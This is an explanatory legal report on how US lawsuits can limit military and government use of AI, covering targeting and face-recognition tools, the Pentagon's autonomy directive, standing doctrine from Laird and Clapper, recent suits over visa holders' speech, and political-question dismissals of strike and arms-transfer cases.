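# Lawsuits as a way to limit military and government use of AI

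## What a lawsuit over government use of AI involves

In a lawsuit over government use of artificial intelligence (AI), a person, company, advocacy group or another government asks a judge to stop, change or expose the way a public body uses AI. In the United States, most such cases go to the federal courts. Defendants include the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense, or "the Pentagon", has used since September 2025) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement. Judges decide whether officials broke a law that the particular plaintiff may enforce, not whether a use of AI is wise. The open question is whether such rulings can set binding limits on government use of AI in war, surveillance, policing and administration.

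### The uses people sue over

Targeting is the use with the most at stake. The Maven Smart System, whose lead contractor is the data company Palantir, searches satellite images, drone feeds, social media and data from brokers for people and objects of interest. During the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly relied on Maven, combined with Anthropic's AI model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), an overview by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The system may well have improved since.

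The military buys bulk commercial data that includes Americans' personal information, and AI lets analysts piece together a person's movements and associations from it.

The tool that comes up most in immigration enforcement is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face or fingerprints and identifies them for an agent. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Plaintiffs in a complaint cited by Biometric Update, a trade news site, allege that the app launched around June 2025 and has been used more than 100,000 times since. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) pointed out, based on DHS's own privacy paperwork, that people cannot opt out of a scan and that the agency keeps the data, including US citizens' data, for 15 years.

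Civilian agencies also use software to help decide who gets benefits and how much. A mistake there affects an identifiable person who has a letter about the decision, so it is much easier to challenge in court than a mistake in a targeting system.

Government purchases of AI can also lead to lawsuits. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has allocated at least $75 billion to AI-driven programmes since 2016, not including secret programmes. Suppliers have their own reasons to sue over this money and their own type of case, the bid protest, in which a company challenges how the government specified or awarded a contract.

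### How little law there is

Congress has written very little law for any of these uses, and the nearest thing on military AI is a draft. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, keep records of how systems select targets, and never leave a nuclear launch decision to AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' texts in mid-October, when the full House had passed its bill but the Senate text was still the committee's. A week later the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include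 strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Pentagon has gone ahead without waiting for Congress. On 2 December its officials set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, two months after Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

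Face recognition by immigration agents is a second gap. DHS Directive 026-11 of September 2023 barred the use of face recognition to profile or target anyone solely for exercising constitutional rights. EPIC alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that DHS withdrew the directive between 14 and 19 February 2025. EPIC and three individuals are now suing DHS over the scanning of protesters. Their main available statute is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress wrote after Watergate with government data banks in mind.

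The Brennan Center found that no judge oversees the military's purchases of data and that the intelligence agencies' internal rules do not meaningfully restrict them. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would bar some of these purchases, was still a proposal as of March 2026.

### Directive 3000.09 and why outsiders cannot enforce it

Where Congress has not legislated, agencies write rules for themselves. The best known of these for AI is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central standard is that weapons must be designed so that the people who command or operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. An autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, generally needs approval from three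 senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the military fields it.

The directive has wide exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do some weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The directive also leaves out anything that is not a weapon system, which on its face seems to exclude Maven, since Maven recommends targets but does not fire. Certain officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch 2023), and in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet had to go through it.

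The directive is less restrictive than people often assume. A writer who helped revise it explained in War on the Rocks that it does not prohibit any autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop for each use of force. In the Brennan Center's interpretation, officials can meet the standard through broader human decisions about where and how to use a weapon. The directive also applies only to the Pentagon. When it came out, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it did not cover the CIA, and that no government-wide policy governed autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

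If the Pentagon fielded a weapon without the review, someone injured by it almost certainly could not sue over the omission. The directive sets out duties that offices of one department owe each other, and officials who ignore it answer to their superiors. American courts do sometimes hold an agency to its own rules, a principle that goes back to the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, but chiefly where a rule protects people who deal with the agency. A weapons-approval procedure does not fit that description well. DHS's face-recognition directive fit better because it protected people subject to face recognition, but an agency can also withdraw its own rules, and EPIC says DHS withdrew this one.

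The Senate committee's text would put the human-judgment standard and the review into a statute, which a later secretary could not cancel on their own authority. A challenger could then cite that statute in court, but would still have to meet the other requirements of a lawsuit.

### The stages of a federal suit

The government can defeat a lawsuit by winning at any one stage. Two cases against DHS illustrate the stages. EPIC brought one, and the State of Illinois and the City of Chicago filed the other on 12 January 2026 over immigration agents' conduct in the Chicago area, including their use of Mobile Fortify. The docket for the Illinois case is on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

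A lawsuit in federal court first needs a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone with a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy. EPIC sued alongside three people who say that agents photographed them or their licence plates while they were lawfully watching immigration operations. One says an agent told her he had "facial recognition". The complaint also lists as an injury the loss of Trusted Traveler status, which gives faster airport screening. If no plaintiff can show that the system affected them in particular, the court will dismiss the case before considering the AI.

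Next, the plaintiff needs a cause of action, a law that entitles this plaintiff to sue over this wrong. In EPIC's case, DHS allegedly broke the Privacy Act, and the right to sue comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute under which courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency actions. Six of the eight counts rest on the APA. The APA is less useful in military cases because it does not cover military authority that commanders exercise in the field in time of war. A suit fails at this point if the plaintiff has no legal way to enforce the rule, even if the government may well have broken it.

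The type of claim determines which court can hear it, and a judge without power over the claim must dismiss it or send it to another court. EPIC and Illinois went to federal district courts, the ordinary trial courts. Bloomberg Government's *DHS, ICE Facial Recognition Tools Accused of Patent Infringement* (2026) reported that SecureNet Solutions, which owns five video-analysis patents, filed a complaint about some of the same DHS tools in the Court of Federal Claims in February 2026. That court can order the government to pay a patent owner but not to stop using the patent. It also hears bid protests. Some disputes go to more than one court. Anthropic went to two in its dispute with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems and may be excluded from contracts.

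The government usually answers with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the court has no jurisdiction or that the alleged facts, even if true, would break no law. It may also argue that the dispute is not justiciable, meaning that it is not of a kind courts will decide. The best-known ground for this is the political question doctrine, which leaves some matters to the elected branches rather than judges and matters most in cases about war. If the motion succeeds, the plaintiffs usually never see the government's documents. In the Illinois case, DHS filed its motion on 16 March. The judge heard argument on 2 September and set the ruling for 17 November, ten months after the suit began. People and groups who are not parties can submit written arguments, called amicus briefs. The judge rejected one and accepted another, from a group that favours tighter immigration control.

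The next stage is normally evidence. In an ordinary suit, both sides must hand over relevant material, a process called discovery. In an APA case, the judge usually looks only at the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. Illinois and Chicago spent much of 2026 arguing over how much evidence they could collect while the motion to dismiss was pending. On 19 October the judge quashed a subpoena they had sent to an immigrant-rights coalition, though they may try again. AI makes this stage harder. According to Human Rights Watch, even a military system's own users may be unable to trace how it reached an output, partly because of classification and trade secrecy, and a plaintiff has much less access than they do. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out when disclosure would endanger national security. A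 plaintiff who cannot get the proof loses, even if the government did break the law.

On the merits, the judge decides whether the government broke the law. In doing so, the judge shows deference by giving extra weight to the government's own judgment, especially on national security. In an APA case, the government wins if the agency can show that it acted within the law and for coherent reasons, even if it cannot show that it chose well.

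If the plaintiff wins, the judge may declare the policy illegal, forbid officials to follow it, or cancel it (called vacatur). Near the start of a case, the judge may also issue a preliminary injunction, which stops the government's action while the lawsuit continues. If the agency drops the practice for good during the lawsuit, the judge may dismiss the case as moot because there is nothing left to order.

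The losing side can appeal, normally to a panel of three judges, and can then ask all the court's active judges to rehear the case (an en banc rehearing) or ask the Supreme Court to review it. A reversal undoes a plaintiff's win. A stay, which suspends the ruling during review, can hurt the plaintiff nearly as much, because the agency can continue the challenged use of AI until the appeal ends.

### What a plaintiff can ask for

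Plaintiffs in these cases want a court to ban a government use of AI, require a fair procedure for it, or order its disclosure, or some combination of these.

To win a ban on a use of AI, a plaintiff needs a law that forbids that use, and few such laws exist. The Privacy Act comes close in one respect, because it bars agencies from keeping records of how a person exercises First Amendment rights unless the records fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. EPIC's case may well depend on that exception.

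Procedural claims are easier to win but achieve less. Under the same act, an agency that wants to put a system of records to a new use must publish a notice and give the public at least 30 days to comment. EPIC alleges that DHS skipped this step. If the plaintiffs won on that point alone, DHS could publish the notice, read the comments and resume scanning. Procedural claims can achieve much more in a benefits case, because a claimant who learns why the software cut a payment can show that the software was wrong.

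Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses, without showing that an AI system harmed them. Winning such a suit does not stop the agency from using the system. Agencies may withhold classified material, so these suits work worst for weapons and intelligence. They are mostly useful for later lawsuits, because the records may show who was scanned or flagged, and those people have standing to sue.

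### What counts as a meaningful constraint

Winning a ruling and limiting a government's use of AI are different achievements. A meaningful constraint is a changed practice that lasts.

Practice changes when agents, analysts or commanders act differently, for example if they stop scanning bystanders or if they confirm a target by some other means before striking it. A new memo that nobody follows does not count, and neither does switching to another vendor's app that does the same job.

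There is no exact standard for how long the change has to last, but DHS's face-recognition directive provides a useful lower bound. By EPIC's account, it stood for about 17 months and disappeared within a month of a new president taking office. A court-ordered limit should last longer than that and survive the appeal, a change of administration and the next version of the software.

A lawsuit's effect is harder to establish than its duration. A losing plaintiff can still bring about change if the agency rewrites its rules to avoid a second suit. When the agency loses, it might drop the tool because of cost rather than the ruling. The evidence to look for is what officials were doing before the suit and a year or two after it.

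## Finding a plaintiff who can show harm

Many suits against government surveillance have failed on standing, before any judge considered whether the surveillance was legal. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court has read those words to require three things of a plaintiff:

- Injury: the harm is concrete, affects this plaintiff in particular, and has either happened or is imminent.
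- Causation: the plaintiff can trace the harm to the action they are challenging.
- Redress: a win in court would probably repair or prevent the harm.

A plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss by plausibly alleging harm, but needs proof of it by summary judgment, when a judge decides the case on written evidence. People under secret surveillance have trouble at both stages because they usually don't know they are being watched.

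### Fear of being watched

After helping to quell riots in Detroit in 1967 and the unrest that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in 1968, the Army decided it needed better information about where disorder might start. It collected reports on public political activity, sent them to Army posts around the country and stored them in a computer data bank at Fort Holabird, Maryland. Christopher Pyle exposed the system in *The Washington Monthly* in January 1970. *Laird v. Tatum and Article III Standing* (2016) quotes his article as saying that nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators were involved. A group of civilians then sued, and their complaint openly relied on the article for its main facts.

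In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 against plaintiffs who had challenged the Army's surveillance system. They argued that the system had a chilling effect, meaning it frightened people out of speaking and protesting. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that a chill can violate the Constitution. But in the earlier cases the government had used some power over the plaintiffs. One state had refused to admit a lawyer who would not answer questions about her associations, and another had dismissed teachers for their politics. The Army had done nothing to these plaintiffs. Most of its information came from newspapers and other published material, and some came from agents who attended public meetings. When the trial judge asked what exactly threatened the plaintiffs, their lawyer replied that in some future disorder the Army might arrive with a list of troublemakers and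 put them in military prisons. The lawyer also said that the plaintiffs' uncertainty about what the Army had in mind was "precisely what causes the chill".

In his dissent, Justice William Douglas called the Army's surveillance power "a cancer in our body politic", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Laird v. Tatum*. By then the Army had destroyed the data bank during a review that coincided with Senate hearings, but it kept one copy of the relevant material because of the lawsuit.

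*Laird* is still the government's best precedent against suits over AI monitoring of public posts. A program that reads social media does roughly what the Army's agents did with newspapers, but on a far larger scale.

### The five guesses in *Clapper*

Forty years later the Court made the rule stricter. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause for each person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves the general procedures. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued on the day the law passed. They spoke regularly with foreigners whom the government was likely to target, and a federal appeals court agreed there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that their communications would be intercepted.

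The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, again 5 to 4, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' theory, in the words of the opinion excerpted by Open Casebook, was a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities". It had five links:

1. The government would target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts. The plaintiffs had no actual knowledge of whom it was targeting, and section 702 does not let it target Americans.
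2. It would use section 702 to do so. It had many other methods, which the suit did not challenge.
3. The surveillance court would approve. The majority was reluctant to guess how independent judges would rule.
4. The government would succeed in collecting the contacts' communications.
5. The plaintiffs would be on the other end of the particular communications it collected.

Some of these guesses were much more likely to be right than others. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that the surveillance court approved almost everything the government asked for, and that the government had the motive and the means to listen. He thought interception was about as likely as most things that people sensibly expect to happen. The second link is the hardest to prove, because a plaintiff who proved that the government had intercepted a call would still have to prove which legal authority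 it had used.

As a fallback, the plaintiffs argued that the risk was already costing them money because they had to take precautions and fly abroad to talk in person. The majority replied that plaintiffs "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. It also rejected the argument that nobody could sue if these plaintiffs could not. It said criminal defendants could challenge the evidence against them, and communications companies could challenge the orders they received.

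In a footnote to the opinion, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of near certainty. In a 2014 case, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it said that either could satisfy the test. Lower courts have since used both standards.

### A leaked order as proof

In June 2013, just over three months after *Clapper*, *The Guardian* published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The order required Verizon Business Network Services to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer, and it sued within a week.

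In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found that the ACLU had standing to challenge the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and that the programme was illegal. The ACLU did not have to speculate about whether its records were collected, because the government's own order showed that they were. The government argued that nobody was harmed until an official looked at the records. The court held that the collection was itself an injury. It added that whenever an analyst ran a query, the NSA's computers searched every record in the database, including the ACLU's, even if no person saw the result. This reasoning may be especially useful in AI cases, because an agency can have software examine millions of people and show its staff only a few.

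The evidence had to cover the plaintiff's own phone company, though. The conservative lawyer Larry Klayman had won an injunction against the same programme, but the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit overturned it in August 2015, largely because he was a customer of Verizon Wireless and the leaked order covered a different Verizon company. By then Congress had already passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection that November.

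Plaintiffs can't rely on leaks, because most programmes are never leaked. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation got past the pleading stage in its case against the NSA without a leaked order that named it. It argued that it had so many communications that the agency must have copied some. The foundation later lost over secret evidence.

### Who is able to sue

The best plaintiff is usually someone the government has visibly acted against. EPIC's three co-plaintiffs, for example, know the government targeted them. But people in that position may be afraid to sue, particularly if they are not citizens, and often want only their own problem solved. The government can sometimes end the case by solving that problem.

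Criminal defendants don't have to establish standing to defend themselves, because the government brought the case. But they do need to learn where the evidence came from. Federal law requires prosecutors to notify defendants when they use evidence derived from section 702 surveillance. The government told the Supreme Court in *Clapper* that defendants would get this notice, but prosecutors had been interpreting the requirement so narrowly that defendants weren't getting it. The Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013.

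Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, in 2011 for trying to support terrorists abroad, and Hasbajrami pleaded guilty. Prosecutors disclosed the surveillance only in 2014, and the trial judge then let Hasbajrami withdraw the plea and challenge the evidence. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld most of the collection but ruled that searching the stored data for an American's communications might need separate justification. In December 2024, a district judge held that the searches in this case had violated the Fourth Amendment, but she refused to exclude the evidence because agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time. The ruling came thirteen years after the arrest, but it established a limit that no outside group had been able to get a court to consider.

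An association can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could sue individually, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members don't have to take part individually. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). It suits surveillance cases well, because a member who is afraid to sue doesn't have to be a plaintiff. The association still has to identify a specific injured member. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Court rejected the argument that a group with so many members was statistically certain to include someone who would be harmed. Judges have disagreed over whether an association can identify the injured member by a pseudonym.

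An association can also sue over harm to itself, such as lost members or events it could not hold, but its claim is weaker if the only harm is money it spent responding to the government's actions.

States have the lawyers and money to sue, and they do not risk deportation as some individual plaintiffs do. But a state cannot sue the federal government simply to protect its residents from it, so it must show an injury of its own. States' strongest claims concern data that they gave the federal government for another purpose. Twenty states sued in July 2025 after the federal health department gave their Medicaid records to immigration authorities. A judge temporarily blocked the sharing the following month but later allowed some of it to resume. Indirect costs of federal policy are a weaker basis for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could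 not challenge federal priorities for immigration arrests, even though they had shown that the policy cost them money.

AI suppliers can establish standing most easily. A company that loses a contract, or is ordered to hand over its customers' data, has an obvious injury. It also knows things about the system that no outsider does. But few companies want to sue a customer as large as the US government, and those that do are protecting their business. Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon are unusual because the dispute began over limits on how the military could use its model, but the injury that got the company into court was still commercial.

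### What AI changes

Hasbajrami learned about the surveillance because a statute required notice. No general federal law requires an agency to tell people that an AI system flagged them. Someone whose face is scanned in the street can at least see the agent holding up a phone. But when software scans people's posts or ranks them for investigation, they see only the result, such as a visa revocation or an extra search at the airport. They may suspect the software, but the agency could have acted on a tip.

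AI makes part of the *Clapper* problem easier, however. If a system examines everyone in a group, a member of the group doesn't need to guess whether it examined them, so the alleged scale of a programme matters a lot in these complaints. In the unions' suit described below, the plaintiffs allege that the government monitors every visa holder and noncitizen in the country, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

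It is also unclear whether an automated scan injures anyone. *ACLU v. Clapper* helps plaintiffs, but it concerned private phone records that the government had seized, and public posts look more like the newspapers in *Laird*. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a Supreme Court decision about a private company, makes things worse for plaintiffs. A credit bureau's software had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alert had stayed in the company's files. By that logic, if an AI system wrongly labels someone a threat, that person may have no injury until somebody uses the label.

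### The suits over visa holders' speech

Since 2025, several groups have sued over the government's treatment of noncitizens who express political views, and they have had more success establishing standing than *Laird* and *Clapper* would suggest.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), three of its campus chapters and the Middle East Studies Association filed the first of these cases on 25 March 2025, in federal court in Massachusetts. They challenged the arrest, detention and deportation of students and faculty over pro-Palestinian activism. Noncitizens had withdrawn from conferences and stayed home from protests, and the groups argued that their citizen members were losing the chance to hear them, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the plaintiffs.

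Judge William Young let most of the case proceed that April, Lawfare reported. But he dismissed a claim that the policy was too vague, reasoning that the constitutional requirement of clarity does not apply to unwritten policies (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2025).

The trial in July 2025 showed how hard it can be to establish AI's role. Officials described a "Tiger Team" of analysts who wrote reports on protesters, and one testified that many of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hating Israel and Jews. The plaintiffs did not need to prove that software had selected anyone, because they were challenging the deportations. On 30 September, Judge Young ruled that officials had pursued the policy to chill speech, in violation of the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act.

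On 22 January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also ordered a "sanction" that would let members of the two associations quickly challenge any adverse change to their immigration status, but the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit stayed that part. In August the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling and block the policy permanently. The written arguments are complete, but the court has not set a date for oral argument.

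The appeal also raises a problem with suing through an association. If an order protects only members, they may have to identify themselves to the government they fear. ACLU lawyers argue in *AAUP v Rubio Amicus Brief* (2026) that the remedy must respect the privacy of membership and should not cause the harm the suit was meant to prevent.

*UAW v. State Department* concerns AI more directly, because the plaintiffs challenge the monitoring itself. Three unions, the United Automobile Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers, sued in New York on 16 October 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is among their lawyers. In EFF's *Supplemental Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that the government uses automated tools and AI to find noncitizens who express views it dislikes, and that it publicly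 threatens such people with immigration enforcement.

The unions surveyed their members. Among respondents who knew of the programme, over 60 percent of UAW members and over 30 percent of CWA members said they had changed their social media activity because of it. Among noncitizens, the figures were over 80 and over 40 percent, according to EFF's announcement as reproduced in beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance*. Because the figures cover only respondents who had heard of the programme, they are weak evidence about the membership as a whole. One injured member is enough for standing, but after *Summers* the unions must identify that member and can't rely on percentages alone.

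The government moved to dismiss the case, arguing in the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the unions lacked standing and that immigration law bars suits of this kind. In EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the unions claimed three injuries: members had stopped speaking, other members had lost the chance to hear them, and the unions themselves had been harmed as organisations.

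While the judge considered the motion, the unions kept sending him new rulings that they said supported them. Smith (2026) reported in *Unions Say High Court Backs Standing In AI Surveillance Suit* that one was an April 2026 Supreme Court decision in a dispute over a state subpoena for a charity's donor records. In another, from July, a judge in Washington temporarily blocked a visa policy aimed at researchers who study social media. The Knight First Amendment Institute helped bring that case. The last ruling came in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), in which a student newspaper is challenging the laws that officials use to revoke visas and deport people over their speech. The judge in that case had earlier rejected a government motion based only on standing.

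On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' case, ruling that they had "organizational and associational standing", according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Femia (2026) called the ruling the unions' first major win in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*. The judge told the government to answer the complaint by 16 October and set a conference for 21 October. By mid-November he had not granted the unions any relief.

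The public threats probably distinguish this case from *Laird*. The Army collected information quietly and threatened no one, while officials in 2025 announced that they were reading posts and revoking visas. If an agency ran the same software without announcing it, its targets would have a much weaker case. The ruling also came early in the lawsuit, and the unions will need evidence of how the monitoring works by summary judgment, the stage at which the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost.

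### Signs that a standing claim will fail

A complaint is likely to fail if it contains facts about the AI system but none about the plaintiff. A press investigation can show that an agency bought an AI tool and what the tool does, but the plaintiff still needs something that connects them to the tool, such as a scan, a letter, an agent's remark, or membership in a group that the agency monitors in full.

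Standing is also harder to show when the decision that hurt the plaintiff was made by someone with their own reasons for it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over claims that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court found no standing, mainly because the platforms had their own moderation policies and the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials. An agency could similarly argue that a consular officer, not the software, refused a plaintiff's visa.

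Organisations often cite the money they spent fighting a policy as their injury. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Training sessions and public campaigns about a surveillance tool probably won't establish standing unless the tool also disrupted the organisation's ordinary work.

Past harm does not by itself entitle a plaintiff to an injunction. Los Angeles police had choked Adolph Lyons during a traffic stop, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) the Supreme Court held that he could seek damages but not an injunction, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. Justice Brett Kavanaugh relied on that case in September 2025, when the Court allowed immigration agents to resume roving stops in Los Angeles. Someone whom an agent scanned once at a protest will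 face the same objection, and their best answer is that they attend protests regularly and agents keep scanning people there.

Finally, a plaintiff can prove a real injury and still lose because a ruling would not cure it. In June 2025 the D.C. Circuit rejected two documentary film groups' challenge to a rule requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media history. Even if the rule had injured the groups, they had not shown that winning would help them, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025). In March 2026 human rights groups lost a challenge to an arrangement under which El Salvador held people the United States had deported. The judge accepted that they had shown injury and causation, but not that a ruling would remedy the injury, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights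 v. Department of State*. The government described the arrangement as not legally binding. A plaintiff who asks a court to cancel an AI contract should therefore check whether the agency could go on doing the same thing without it.

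## Suing over strikes, targeting and arms transfers

Someone whose house was destroyed by a missile can easily show an injury, but American courts have mostly dismissed such suits because the judges thought they should not rule on the strike at all. No US court appears to have ruled yet on a strike that an AI system helped to plan, so the best guide to how such a case would go is the record of suits over missiles, drones and weapons sold to allies.

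### The political question doctrine

A judge can dismiss a case as a political question even if the plaintiff may be right about the law. The modern version of the doctrine comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a case about voting districts in Tennessee. The Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question, which Chappell (2024), in *Why Courts Don’t Enforce Arms Transfer Restrictions Under U.S. Law*, applies to weapons cases. In plain terms they are:

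1. The Constitution gives the issue to Congress or the president.
2. Judges have no workable legal standard for deciding it.
3. A decision would require a policy choice that judges should not make.
4. A ruling would show disrespect for the other branches.
5. The country has an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
6. Conflicting statements from different branches would cause embarrassment.

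Meeting any one of the tests in *Baker v. Carr* is enough for a case to be dismissed as a political question. The Supreme Court also warned in *Baker* that a case does not become a political question just because it touches foreign relations, but the tests are loose enough that a judge who wants to avoid a military case can usually find one that fits.

Judges used to be more willing to review military action. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship because his orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. According to *War and Justiciability*, by the law professor Stephen Vladeck, courts routinely reviewed wartime actions until Vietnam, when they began to dismiss challenges to the war itself. After the September 11 attacks, some courts also dismissed claims by individuals whom US forces had harmed.

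### *El-Shifa*, *Al-Aulaqi* and *Jaber*

In August 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. President Bill Clinton said the factory was connected to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. Its owners denied this and first sought $50 million in compensation, arguing that the government had taken their property. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2004, holding that it could not review the president's decision to treat the factory as enemy property.

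The owners also sued in Washington. By the time all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit heard *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), they were asking for a retraction and for declarations that the failure to compensate them broke international law and that officials had defamed them. Judge Thomas Griffith, writing for the majority, distinguished the wisdom of a military action, which courts cannot review, from "purely legal issues" such as whether the government had authority to act. The owners lost because a court could not decide either claim without deciding whether the factory had the connections Clinton described. Four of the nine judges would have dismissed the case on the ordinary ground that the claims had no basis in law. One of them, Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, objected that the majority's approach could let presidents ignore statutes in wartime.

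The second case concerned Anwar al-Aulaqi, a US citizen and cleric living in Yemen who was reportedly on government kill lists. His father asked a court to bar the government from killing him unless he posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that only lethal force could stop, and to make it disclose its criteria for targeting citizens. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), Judge John Bates ruled that the father had no standing to sue for an adult son who could have come forward himself and had shown no wish to. Bates also found that the case raised a political question, because a judge would have to assess intelligence about the threat and the alternatives to force. He called this conclusion "somewhat unsettling". A drone strike killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011.

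In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), the plaintiffs tried to draft their claim so that it avoided the political question doctrine. A drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamir in August 2012 had killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a police officer. Their family asked for no money, only a declaration that the strike was illegal under the Torture Victim Protection Act and international law, relying on the distinction in *El-Shifa* between the legality of a strike and its wisdom. The D.C. Circuit held that it could not decide whether the strike was legal without second-guessing the decision to launch it. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one complaining that nobody else was checking the drone programme either and calling congressional oversight "a joke".

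The closest thing to a suit over algorithmic targeting failed on standing. Documents from the Snowden leak showed that SKYNET, an NSA program that looked for suspected couriers in phone records, had flagged Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. Zaidan sued, arguing that he was probably on a kill list. In 2018 a judge in Washington ruled that being flagged by SKYNET did not show this. She let an American co-plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue because he described five strikes that had narrowly missed him in Syria. He then lost over state secrets, and lost again in 2021 when the D.C. Circuit found that he had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the strikes. An AI system's output is therefore weak evidence of injury unless the plaintiff can connect it to a later military action.

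### Suits to stop arms transfers

Congress has passed several laws that restrict arms transfers. The Leahy Law, for example, forbids aid to any foreign security unit when there is credible information that it has committed gross human rights violations. Nobody has managed to enforce these laws in court. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer whom Chappell quotes, said that "there is no Leahy court."

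Standing is harder to show in an arms-transfer case than in a strike case because a foreign government makes the decision that hurts the plaintiff. Survivors of an Emirati airstrike on a refugee centre in Libya, carried out with an American-made plane, sued to cancel a later US sale to the United Arab Emirates. They lost in 2024 because they could not show that the new sale would be a substantial factor in future strikes. It can also be hard to show that a ruling would provide redress. In *Talenti v. Clinton*, a man whose property Italy had allegedly seized invoked a law that cuts off aid to governments that do this. The court saw no reason to think Italy would pay him if the aid stopped. The law also let the president waive the cut-off after notifying Congress, so the government could have complied without stopping the aid.

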